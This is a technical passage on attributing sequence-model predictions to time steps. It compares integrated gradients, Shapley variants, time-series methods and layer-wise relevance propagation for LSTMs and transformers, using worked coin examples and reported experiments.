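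When the coins are added in time order, the model's output for (1, 1, 1) is 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the credits are (0, 1, 2). For (1, 1, 0), the output is 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the credits are (0, 1, 0). The first coin gets 0 both times. When the third coin lands on 1, it gets the entire joint contribution because the first coin has already been added.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. For a given order, each input's credit is the increase in v when it joins the inputs before it. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over all n! orders. If unknown inputs are set to baseline values, each order corresponds to a route from the baseline to the actual inputs, along which the inputs change one at a time. The time-ordered route is one of the n! routes in the average.

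In half of the orders for (1, 1, 1), the first coin comes before the third and the third gets the joint 2, while in the other half the first coin gets it. Averaging over all the orders gives (1, 1, 1), the same as IG. IG and Shapley values give the same attributions for any model that is a sum of products of distinct inputs, because both divide each product equally among its inputs.

On other models, IG, Shapley values and the time-ordered route divide the same total differently, although all three are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG gives x₁ the full credit of 1 because x₁ is always the smaller of the two on the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each input ½. The time-ordered route gives all the credit to x₂, because raising x₁ does not change the output while x₂ is still 0.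 Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the IG and Shapley results "somewhat subjective".

Axioms narrow the choice of path but don't settle it. Completeness can't distinguish between paths, because every path satisfies it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies a family of path methods that all satisfy completeness but highlight different inputs. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight line with another path preserves IG's axioms except possibly symmetry, which requires that inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry, but *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that averages over several paths can preserve it too.

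Researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that IG is unique, so those claims had to be corrected. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that single out IG within a class of baseline methods. Such a theorem gives a reason to use IG only to someone who wants every axiom in the set, and credits that use only past inputs can't satisfy symmetry.

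### Filling in the inputs that have not arrived

The definition of v(S) leaves open what the model should receive in place of the unknown inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several answers, three of which matter here:

- a fixed baseline, v(S) = F(x on S, x′ elsewhere);
- random baselines, where v(S) is the average of F(x on S, X′ elsewhere) over records X′ drawn from the data;
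- the conditional expectation, where v(S) is the average of F(X) over records X that agree with x on S.

The conditional expectation leads back to prediction differences. Suppose the inputs enter in time order. After step t the known set is {1, …, t}, and

v({1, …, t}) = E[F(X) | x₁, …, xₜ].

A perfect prefix predictor of the model's output would give exactly this value after t steps. The credit of step t on the time-ordered route is therefore the prediction after step t minus the prediction after step t − 1. If the model is ideal, so that F(X) is the expected outcome given the full sequence, then averaging F(X) over the possible continuations gives E[y | x₁, …, xₜ], and each step's credit is the change in the expected outcome at that step.

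For (1, 1, 1), this again gives the ideal prefix predictor's credits of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A prediction difference is thus the credit an input receives under one of the orders that the Shapley value averages over.

With random baselines, the equality holds only if the later inputs are independent of the earlier ones, which is true of the coins but not of the blood tests. The model in the earlier blood test example ignores the morning test and outputs 1 if the evening test is abnormal, and the two tests agree nine times out of ten. When both are abnormal, the credits are as follows.

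| Unknown inputs | Order | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | Time order | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Conditional expectation | Average of both orders | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random baselines | Either | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Averaging over orders reduces the credit given to the unused test but doesn't remove it. Sundararajan and Najmi regard such credit as a serious fault, since an auditor could conclude that a model uses a forbidden variable when it doesn't. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, and the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven.

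In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), Frye, Rowat and Feige take the opposite view and defend conditional expectations. They object that random baselines produce impossible records, such as a person who has never married but whose relationship status is "husband". The model's output on such a record may mean nothing. Fixed baselines have the same weakness. Shapley values require mixtures of input and baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues had already suspected that these mixtures have this problem.

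Conditional expectations are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a record whose every value is unique in the training data, as readings with many decimal places usually are. Once one value is known, the only matching record is that record itself, so the first input in any order gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every input an equal share, whatever the model does. Adding the inputs only in time order would give all the credit to the first step.

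The estimate therefore has to generalise from similar records, as a trained prefix predictor does. Time order makes this easier in one respect, because the predictor only has to be good on the n + 1 prefixes of each sequence, whereas exact Shapley values require v for all 2ⁿ subsets, including ones like "only steps 3, 8 and 11".

### Restricting the permitted orders

Between a single order and all n! of them lies a range of possibilities. Frye and colleagues give each order π a weight w(π), with the weights adding up to 1, and define the asymmetric Shapley value of input i as

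Σ w(π) · [v(i and the inputs before it in π) − v(the inputs before it in π)].

Weighting every order of inputs equally gives the ordinary Shapley value. Unequal weights can break symmetry, but they preserve completeness, linearity and zero credit for an input that never changes v. Putting all the weight on time order gives the time-ordered route. If v is also defined by conditional expectations, the resulting credits are the prediction differences.

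A complete attribution method cannot be symmetric if its credits use only past inputs. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands on 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone moves the forecast from 0.5, so the two have interchangeable roles. A complete and symmetric method must therefore give each coin 0.25 when the outcome is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0. The sign of the first coin's credit then depends on the second toss, which a past-only method can't allow.

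Frye and colleagues drop symmetry for a different reason. If one input fully determines another, the two carry the same information and must receive equal Shapley values. But if the first caused the second, an analyst may want to give the cause all the credit. Frye and colleagues make this possible by permitting only orders in which known causes precede their effects. In a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, they placed age, sex, native country and race before education, occupation and the other inputs. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts many of the inputs that come after it.

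The weights can also express a partial order, which suits records where several measurements arrive together. An analyst can fix the order between time steps and average over all orders within a step, so that all the blood tests in a 10 o'clock panel are treated equally and the result is still past-only. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, accepts partial orders of this kind.

Frye and colleagues tested time order on a recurrent network that recognised epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. After the first 25 steps, the asymmetric Shapley values had fallen by a factor of about 100. The ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. This comparison does not isolate the effect of time order, because the ordinary values also used random baselines, while the asymmetric ones used conditional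 expectations. To check the asymmetric values, they trained a separate classifier on each prefix length. The classifiers' accuracies closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values.

Each of these credits is the change in the probability assigned to the true class at one time step, averaged over the data. For an ideal predictor of a two-way outcome, this average is exactly twice the mean squared prediction difference at that step. The experiment therefore measured, up to a factor of two, how much of the explained variance comes from each time step.

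It also shows how a reader could misunderstand the result. A seizure typically lasts 30 to 120 seconds, so every part of a one-second recording is equally informative. The first 25 steps get nearly all the credit only because they come first. The credits correctly record what each step added, but a reader who took them to show where the signs of a seizure are would be badly wrong.

### The coins under each method

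The table shows the results for the two sequences that differ only in the last toss. The averaged versions use conditional expectations, which are the same as random baselines when the coins are independent.

| Method | Credits for (1, 1, 1) | Credits for (1, 1, 0) | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | Retrospective |
| Shapley, averaged | 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.5, −0.75 | Retrospective |
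| Time order, zero baseline | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Past-only |
| Time order, averaged | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | Past-only |

The first coin's credit changes with the last toss under IG and Shapley values, but not when inputs are added in time order. The second coin doesn't interact with the others, so its credit depends on the reference but not on the order.

In computing the Shapley values, only the relative order of the first and third coins matters. For (1, 1, 1), the three coins get credits of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 when the first coin is added before the third, and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 when the third is added before the first. The mean is 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75. For (1, 1, 0), the credits are 0.5, 0.5 and −1 when the first coin is added before the third, and 0, 0.5 and −0.5 when the third is added before the first. Once the third coin has landed on 0, the first coin makes no difference, so hindsight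 lowers the first coin's Shapley value to 0.25.

### Adaptations to time series

Researchers have adapted both methods to sequences, with different aims. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023), a software library for explaining time-series models, introduces two methods that exclude later inputs by cutting the sequence off at step t.

Temporal Integrated Gradients holds steps 1 to t − 1 at their actual values and moves only step t from its baseline to its actual value. Since nothing else moves, the credits of the measurements at step t add up to

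F(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − F(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x′ₜ).

This method uses only past inputs. It resembles a prediction difference, but it subtracts the prediction made with a baseline value at step t instead of the prediction made before step t. The terms for successive steps no longer cancel, so the credits needn't add up to the change in the prediction.

The published definition then divides the credits by their norm, a measure of their overall size. If the norm covers all time steps, as the notation suggests, later inputs can change the credits already given to earlier ones. The ratio between two early credits stays fixed, but both shrink when a later step receives a large credit. Keeping the undivided credits avoids this problem for anyone who needs a permanent record.

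Time Forward Tunnel is a wrapper for other attribution methods. It cuts the sequence at t, runs the chosen method on the prediction at t, and keeps only the credit of step t. With IG, all t steps move together from the baseline, unlike in Temporal Integrated Gradients. The kept credits are also past-only. The library can also return credits for every pair of an input time and a prediction time, but these are prefix-restricted, since an input's credit can differ from one prediction to the next. By default, the wrapper can explain whatever the model predicts at time t. In classification, if the predicted class changes from "survives" to "dies" between two steps, the credits of those steps refer to different outputs and can't be compared.

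Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) designed *TIMING* to address two problems they see with ordinary IG on time series. With a baseline of zeros, all values scale together along the path, so the pattern over time stays intact and IG can't measure the effect of breaking it. The scaled series may also be unlike anything in the training data. Their method therefore keeps randomly chosen segments at their actual values while the rest of the series moves from zero. Each point in the series is credited with its average IG over the random choices in which it moves. To save time, the program draws a new random choice at each point on the path instead of computing a complete path for each choice.

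The segments that stay in place can lie after the point that gets the credit, so TIMING is retrospective. Jang and colleagues prove that it also lacks completeness. In the coin example, suppose that when one coin is being credited, each of the others stays in place with probability ½. For (1, 1, 1), the first coin gets 2 if the third stays and 1 if the third moves with it, which averages 1.5. The third coin likewise gets 1.5 and the second gets 1, so the total is 4 instead of 3.

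| Method | Credits for (1, 1, 1) | Credits for (1, 1, 0) | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Integrated Gradients, before division | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | Past-only |
| Time Forward Tunnel with IG | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Past-only |
| TIMING, with single points in place of segments | 1.5, 1, 1.5 | 0, 1, 0 | Retrospective |

The first two rows use the ideal forecasts for the shorter prefixes and a baseline of zeros. In the second row, the credits for (1, 1, 1) happen to equal those of ordinary IG, but the first coin's credit stays at 1 when the last toss changes.

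Jang and colleagues report that, on a faithfulness measure they designed, TIMING scored 0.366 and IG scored 0.342 for predictions of death in intensive care, each with a standard error of 0.021. Using single points instead of segments gave at most 0.354. TIMING's improvement over IG was much larger on industrial boiler data, where the score rose from 0.75 to 1.58, but only about 1% on freezer data. IG came second or close to it on most of the real datasets, ahead of several methods designed for time series.

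*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for forecasting models retrospectively, treating each measurement at each time as a separate input. Its v(S) is the negative squared error of the forecast when inputs outside S are replaced by their training-data averages. A positive credit means that the measurement made the forecast more accurate. This credit can be computed only once the true value is known, so TempShap needs the outcome as well as the later inputs. Replacing the error with the forecast itself removes the need for the outcome, but not for the later inputs.

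A day of hourly weather data with 14 measurements has 336 such inputs, and 2³³⁶ subsets. Zhao and colleagues therefore sample random orders and run through each one forwards and backwards. If inputs interact only in pairs, averaging the credits from one order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. This holds for the coins, where the Shapley values are the mean of the averaged credits in time order (0.5, 0.5 and 1) and in reverse order (1, 0.5 and 0.5).

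### Weighing order against hindsight

Adding inputs in time order tends to give more credit to the first of several redundant inputs and to the last of several inputs that matter only in combination. This holds for either way of filling in unknown inputs, and prediction differences have the same tendency. Favouring the first redundant input makes sense if it caused the later ones, as in Frye and colleagues' argument about income, but order of arrival is weak evidence of cause. Two temperature readings an hour apart may both reflect the same infection, and a result can reach the record long after the event it describes.

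Averaging over orders treats redundant and joint inputs more evenly. Zhao and colleagues tested redundancy with two equally noisy copies of one signal. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, TempShap's credits for the pair added up to 104% of the pair's joint contribution, while removing one input at a time accounted for only 50%. At a correlation of 0.20, the difference between the methods was indistinguishable from noise. Averaging over orders doesn't guarantee an equal split, because a trained model may rely more on one copy than the other. When Zhao and colleagues treated each copy's whole history as a single input, the split was uneven and varied between training runs.

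A drawback of averaged Shapley values is that an input's credit depends on later inputs, so the first coin can get 0.75 or 0.25 for the same toss. They suit an audit of a finished sequence, but not a live display or a program learning from delayed rewards.

The baseline can matter as much as the order. With a baseline of zeros, both IG and time order give no credit to an input that equals zero. For example, the last toss in (1, 1, 0) reduced the expected outcome from 2 to 1, but both methods give it 0. With averages as the baseline, its credit is −0.75 from IG and −1 in time order. Similarly, if a hospital model's baseline consists of normal values, a normal result never gets credit for being reassuring. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, but it is often unclear what "no signal" would mean for a sequence.

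The choice of replacement values also affects the tests. Zhao and colleagues deleted measurements in the order of their credits and measured how quickly the forecasts got worse. When they replaced the deleted values with averages, TempShap's ranking did better than one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs. When they estimated the deleted values from the remaining ones, it did better in only 11. The estimates were poor on one of the three datasets, but without that dataset TempShap still did better in only 5 of 18 runs. The credits' position in time was more stable. Switching from averages to conditional estimates moved the centre of the credits by one hour or less in most of the hourly cases, and by three days in the worst case, a model of daily exchange rates with a 24-day window.

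An analyst can record the prediction differences as the steps arrive and compute Shapley values when the sequence is complete. If both methods average over unknown inputs in the same way, their credits have the same total, so the changes from the first set to the second sum to zero. For (1, 1, 0) the credits change from 0.5, 0.5 and −1 to 0.25, 0.5 and −0.75. The first coin's credit falls by 0.25 because its value depended on the third toss, which failed, and the third coin's negative credit shrinks by the same amount.

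## Layer-wise relevance propagation through recurrent and attention models

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a prediction with one run of the model and one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley values need many runs. The backward pass divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the inputs. Sebastian Bach and colleagues proposed LRP in 2015 for networks that classify images, and others later adapted it to LSTMs and transformers. Because the backward pass starts from the final output, the credit LRP gives each time step is normally retrospective. How much that credit depends on later inputs varies with the architecture, and in one simple kind of memory it doesn't depend on them at all.

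### The backward rule

Most neurons compute a weighted sum. Let aᵢ be the output of neuron i in one layer, wᵢⱼ its weight in the sum of neuron j in the next layer, and zⱼ the total of that sum. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, meaning its share of the final output, then neuron i gets

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

When a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. A function with one input and one output, such as tanh, passes its relevance on unchanged because there is only one input to receive it.

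The shares of Rⱼ add up to Rⱼ, so every layer has the same total relevance. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compare this conservation of relevance with Kirchhoff's law for electric current. The credits of the inputs therefore add up to F(x), which is completeness with a reference value of 0. (In practice, neurons also add constant terms to their sums. These constants take a share that goes no further, so the inputs' credits don't quite reach the total.)

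The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with relevance 1, their credits are 30 and −29. A common remedy is to add a small number to the denominator. With 0.1 added, the credits shrink to 15 and −14.5, but they sum to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

### Dividing a product

The rule has no obvious extension to products, because factors don't contribute separate amounts to the result. LSTMs compute products at every time step, when each gate scales a signal by a number between 0 and 1. An LRP rule for LSTMs must therefore specify how to divide the relevance of each product between the gate and the signal.

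The coin example, y = 2x₁x₃ + x₂, has the same problem. For (1, 1, 1), the weighted-sum rule assigns 2 to the product x₁x₃ and 1 to the second coin. The relevance of the first and third coins depends on how we divide the 2 between them.

| Rule for the product x₁x₃ | Credits for (1, 1, 1) | Credits for (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ is a gate and gets nothing | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Equal split | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
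| x₁ is a gate and gets nothing | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 0 |

When the last coin lands on 0, the product is zero and has no relevance to pass on, so the first coin gets no credit under any rule. The first coin's credit therefore changes with the last toss under the first two rules. The rule in the bottom row is past-only in this example, and its credits equal those from adding the coins in time order with a baseline of zeros. The same is true for any sum of products of inputs if all of each product's relevance goes to its latest factor.

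The usual rules for LSTMs distinguish factors by their role, not by when they arrive. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares four of them. One gives all the relevance to the signal, another splits it equally between the gate and the signal, and the other two divide it in proportion to the values that enter the gate and the signal, with or without their signs. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer another rule, which rescales each factor to run from 0 to 1 over its observed range and divides the relevance in proportion to the rescaled values. For example, a gate at 0.9 of its range would get three times as much relevance as a signal at 0.3.

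The argument for assigning all the relevance to the signal is that gates are meant to control the flow of information, not carry it. Arras and colleagues also give a mathematical justification. In a standard LSTM, the gate is a sigmoid, which is always positive, and the signal is a tanh, which is zero when its input is zero. The nearest point where their product is zero therefore has the same gate input and a signal input of zero. In a first-order expansion around that point, the gate's term is a derivative times the change in the gate's input. That change is zero, so the gate receives no relevance.

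They tested the rules on LSTMs with a single memory cell. Each network read a sequence of numbers, two of them marked, and learned to output the sum of the marked two. The correct credits are known because each marked number contributes its own value. When the signal received all the credit, the correlation between credits and numbers was above 0.999. When the signal and gate split the credit equally, the correlation was 0.29 for the earlier marked number and 0.51 for the later one, and almost half of the credit (by absolute size) went to unmarked numbers. When the task was subtraction, giving all the credit to the signal was the only one of the four rules that passed, but its results got worse in networks with more memory cells, possibly because those networks also stored numbers in their gates.

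The ranking was similar on film reviews. Arras and colleagues removed up to five words from each sentence in order of credit and measured the effect on the classifier. Giving everything to the signal did about as well as the best alternatives on correctly classified sentences, while the other three rules were hardly better than removing words at random. (This classifier read each sentence in both directions, so its credits could depend on later words whatever the rule.)

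### A memory that never forgets

Arjona-Medina and colleagues work out the LRP credits exactly for a memory cell without a forget gate. At step t, the cell adds a signal zₜ, scaled by an input gate iₜ, to what it already holds:

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ, with c₀ = 0.

All the quantities are positive, and the prediction after the last step is y = h(cₙ) for some function h. If we treat the gate as a fixed weight, the signal receives all the relevance of the product.

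The backward pass gives the final memory the whole output, so R(cₙ) = y. The memory at each step is a sum of two parts, the old memory and the new entry, and the rule for sums divides its relevance between them:

R(cₜ₋₁) = (cₜ₋₁ / cₜ) · R(cₜ)

R(zₜ) = (iₜzₜ / cₜ) · R(cₜ).

Going back from step n to step t multiplies the fractions cₙ₋₁/cₙ, cₙ₋₂/cₙ₋₁ and so on down to cₜ/cₜ₊₁. All the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves R(cₜ) = (cₜ/cₙ) · y. Substituting this into the second equation, and using the fact that cₙ is the sum of all the entries, gives

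credit of step t = iₜzₜ / (i₁z₁ + … + iₙzₙ) · y.

The numerator is the amount that step t wrote to memory. It depends only on inputs up to step t. Later inputs affect the credit through the total in the denominator and through the output y.

If the output is the memory, y = cₙ, these two influences cancel. The credit of step t is then iₜzₜ, which is past-only and equals the prediction difference. With a nonlinear output function h, the credit no longer equals the prediction difference, for example when the cell receives 1, 2 and 3 and the output is the tanh of their total.

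| After step | Memory | Output | LRP credits | Prediction differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.995 | 0.33, 0.66 | 0.76, 0.23 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.23, 0.005 |

The first step's LRP credit falls from 0.76 to 0.33 and then to 0.17, although its entry in the memory stays at 1. Like integrated gradients, which gives the same credits here, LRP divides a nearly constant output among the steps in proportion to what they wrote. Prediction differences give the first step most of the credit because it arrived when the output could still rise substantially. If the amounts arrived in the order 3, 2, 1, the differences would be 0.995, 0.005 and less than 0.001, whereas LRP would still give 0.50 to the 3 and 0.17 to the 1.

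A later step can change the ranking of earlier credits only if there are several cells, because with one cell it multiplies them all by the same factor. Suppose the output is tanh(A) + tanh(B) for cells A and B. Step 1 writes 1 to cell A and step 2 writes 1 to cell B, so each has a credit of 0.76. If step 3 writes 3 to cell A, step 1's credit falls to 0.25 and step 2's stays at 0.76.

### Restricting the network

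A standard LSTM also has forget and output gates, which later inputs can control. Arras and colleagues show that, when the signal receives all the relevance, an entry's relevance is scaled by the product of all later forget gates. If each of them is 0.9, an entry 20 steps back keeps 12% of its original weight and one 50 steps back keeps 0.5%. The 2017 paper on extracting rules from LSTMs used the same scaling, which makes even the numerator of the credit depend on later inputs. The output gate can block the memory's contents until a later input opens it.

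Both papers therefore design LSTMs in which relevance behaves more simply. Their main restrictions are:

- The forget gate is always 1, so nothing in memory fades.
- The signal is always positive, so entries can't cancel. Without this restriction, entries of 2 and −1.9 would leave 0.1 in memory and get credits of about 2 and −1.9, although the output is only 0.1.
- The signal depends only on the current input, and the gates depend only on the network's earlier outputs. Relevance that reaches the signal at step t then goes to the input at step t and nowhere else.

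A stricter version also removes the output gate, so later inputs can't erase or hide what the cell has stored. They still change the LRP credits through the division and the tanh, as in the table.

The restrictions make a cell less flexible because it can't forget or subtract, and Arras and colleagues expect that the network may need more cells to solve the same problem. The restrictions also have to be in place before training, so they don't help to explain an existing model. A memory that only grows can drift upwards over time. To prevent this, the designs use negative constants that keep the signal and the gate small by default. With a constant of −3 in each and a signal that can reach 2, an uneventful step still adds about 0.0045 to the memory. Over 1,000 such steps the total reaches 4.5, which brings a tanh close to its limit.

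Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the gates still influence the prediction even when they get no relevance, which "may lead to inconsistencies".

### The missing Moneybag

Arras and colleagues found such an inconsistency in a small game. A player moves left or right along a line and can collect a Moneybag and several Coins. Only Coins collected after the Moneybag count, and the reward comes at the end. They trained an LSTM without forget or output gates to predict the reward from the complete sequence of moves, then applied different gate rules to it.

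When the signal received all the relevance, the Coins got credit and the Moneybag got none. The network had learned to count Coins in one part of its memory and to use the Moneybag to open that counter's input gate, so the Moneybag affected the prediction only through a gate. When the relevance was split between the gate and the signal, either equally or proportionally, the Moneybag and the moves that led to it also got credit. A small amount of relevance remained in the input gate at the initial step.

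The rule that had done best on the arithmetic and film-review tests thus missed the event that determined the whole reward. One reason is that its mathematical justification doesn't apply here. The restricted network uses sigmoids for both the gate and the signal, so their product is never zero. The evidence is limited by current standards, since Arras and colleagues show credits for individual sequences from one toy game and don't measure whether the credits help a player learn.

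Under both rules, the Moneybag's credit depends on what happens after the player picks it up. In an idealised version with an equal split, each later Coin would pass half its value to the Moneybag, so the Moneybag's credit would be 0 if no Coins followed and 2.5 if five Coins worth 1 each did. An ideal prefix predictor would instead raise its forecast at the pickup by the increase in expected reward, and the Moneybag's prediction difference would stay the same whatever the player did next.

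### Attention weights as gates

Transformers have no memory cells, but the problem of products recurs in their attention layers. At each position, an attention layer computes a score for every position it can read. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of vectors called values. Each attention weight scales its value as a gate scales a signal.

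Earlier work on transformers held the attention weights constant, which gives all the relevance to the values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split each product equally instead. They show that this equals the Shapley division of a product with a zero baseline. Half of the relevance then belongs to the attention weights and has to continue backwards through the softmax to the scores. If score i has the value xᵢ and produces the weight sᵢ, and the weights have relevances R₁, R₂, …, the score gets

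xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · (R₁ + R₂ + …)).

These amounts don't generally add up to the relevance that came in. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the larger weight has a relevance of 0.5 and the other has none, the scores get 0.13 and 0. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.37 to a hidden constant, reasoning that a softmax has a positive output even when all its inputs are zero.

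Another obstacle is the normalisation layer, which divides a vector by a measure of its own size. A direct linear approximation would lose more than 99% of the relevance there, so they treat the divisor as a constant and pass the relevance through unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the credits by replacing tokens in order of relevance, starting either with the most relevant or with the least relevant. A larger gap between the effects of the two orders is better. For LLaMa 2 with 7 billion parameters, the gap on Wikipedia text was 10.9 with AttnLRP, 7.9 with constant attention weights and 4.1 with integrated gradients. In a question-answering test on Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's most relevant token lay inside the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% when attention was constant. For Flan-T5, whose architecture has fewer nonlinear parts, the figures were 94% and 91%.

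*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study the errors of language models because it is faithful, even though it conserves relevance less strictly. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) identify another way that relevance is lost. Transformers receive each token's position as well as its identity, but earlier LRP methods ignored the relevance that belongs to the position. Their rules treat each input as a pair of token and position, so a time step's relevance can include the effect of its position.

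### When more text arrives

The mask in a GPT-style model limits the relevance of the prediction at position 50 to positions 1 to 50, and later text doesn't change it. But at position 51 the backward pass starts from a new output, which has its own attention weights for the same earlier tokens. A token's credit can therefore change from one prediction to the next, and LRP is prefix-restricted when we rerun it on each new prediction. This applies to constant attention, AttnLRP and the position-aware rules. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, new text can also change the explanation of an earlier position.

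(A language model also predicts a different word at each position, so its credits are comparable over time only if the target stays fixed.)

For example, suppose a single attention step receives three tokens with values of 4, 2 and 0, every attention score is 1, and the prediction is the weighted average of the values so far. The output is 4 after one token, 3 after two and 2 after three.

| Method | Credits after two tokens | Credits after three tokens |
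|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention | 2, 1 | 1.33, 0.67, 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.13, 0.38 | 0.83, 0.33, −0.17 |
| Prediction differences, starting from 0 | 4, −1 | 4, −1, −1 |

The last token has a value of 0 but takes a third of the attention, which lowers the prediction by 1. If the attention weights are treated as constants, the last token gets no credit for this, and the change appears only as smaller credits for the earlier tokens. AttnLRP gives the last token a small negative credit because some relevance passes through the attention scores.

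AttnLRP's credits can also change when the same constant is added to every score, even though the model's prediction stays the same. If every score were 0 instead of 1, the softmax would produce the same weights, but no relevance would pass through the scores, and the three credits would be 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

### LRP compared with ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues published in 2023, assigns credit to input tokens for a logit, the score that a language model gives to a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. A transformer builds this score by adding the outputs of its attention layers and its feedforward layers, which process each position separately. ALTI-Logit first divides the logit among these layers. It then traces the attention layers' shares back to the input tokens, holding the attention weights constant, but doesn't trace the feedforward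 layers' shares, so the token credits alone don't add up to the logit.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared it with LRP on about 29,000 examples of subject–verb agreement. A model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and a good explanation should give the most credit to the verb's subject. The table shows the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so a method that always ranks the subject first would score 1.

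| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Random credits | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit is best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models, by wide margins. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the architectures share most of their components. The reversal is a strong reason to test a method on each model family before choosing it. The comparison assumes that a model that picks the right verb form does so by using the subject, but a model could sometimes rely on another noun with the same grammatical number.

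They also show that both LRP variants are equivalent to multiplying each input by a modified gradient of the logit. A program can compute this product with standard tools by marking certain quantities as constants. This made AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

The credit ALTI-Logit assigns to earlier tokens can change as text arrives, for the same reason it can with LRP. In a masked model, the contributions between earlier positions stay fixed, but ALTI-Logit explains the logit at the newest position, which depends on those positions in new proportions.

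### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (Zimmermann, Berend et al., 2026) describes several backward rules as versions of one two-player game. Play starts at the output and moves back through the network one layer at a time. The turn passes to the other player when play crosses a connection with a negative weight. An input's credit depends on how often play reaches it on one player's turn minus how often it does on the other's, with each route weighted by the connections along it.

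If the players decide only when to stop, their best strategies produce the ordinary gradient. If they also choose which connection to follow, with some randomness in the choice, they produce a family of LRP rules that handle positive and negative contributions separately. In a common version, the positive contributions share 2 times the neuron's relevance and the negative ones share −1 times that relevance. The earlier contributions of 3 and −2.9 would then get credits of 2 and −1 instead of 30 and −29. Zimmermann and colleagues prove these results for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

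For attention layers, the observed attention weights determine the route, and play passes only through the values, as in LRP with constant attention. Changing the amount of randomness in the players' choices gives new rules. On an image transformer, one of these rules scored 0.71 for placing credit on the labelled object, compared with 0.64 for the best existing method tested. But AttnLRP and another LRP rule were more faithful in a test that removed pixels in order of credit. The experiments covered only image models. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that a network's architecture doesn't determine a single correct game.

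The game also shows that similar credits can come from very different calculations. Replacing a trained transformer's weights with random ones changed the routes through the network so much that they differed from the original routes about as much as two random networks' routes differ from each other. But the sizes of the credits still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original sizes.

In a language model, relevance propagation would start from the newest prediction and follow the newest attention weights, so the relevance scores of earlier tokens could change with each new word. The propagation paths from an earlier prediction would stay the same, because the causal mask leaves no path from it to later text.

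## Scoring a new observation by removing it

A prediction difference attributes a change in the prediction to a whole time step. One hour of an intensive-care record can contain 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory results, and a doctor who sees the risk score jump will want to know which of the 28 were responsible. Removal methods identify them by rerunning the model with some of the measurements missing. These methods don't require gradients or access to the network's internals.

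Suppose a model predicts that a patient's risk of death is 0.4, and then two test results, A and B, come back together. Each result is equally likely to be normal or abnormal, independently of the other, and the model's updated prediction depends on both.

| | B normal | B abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| A normal | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A abnormal | 0.5 | 0.8 |

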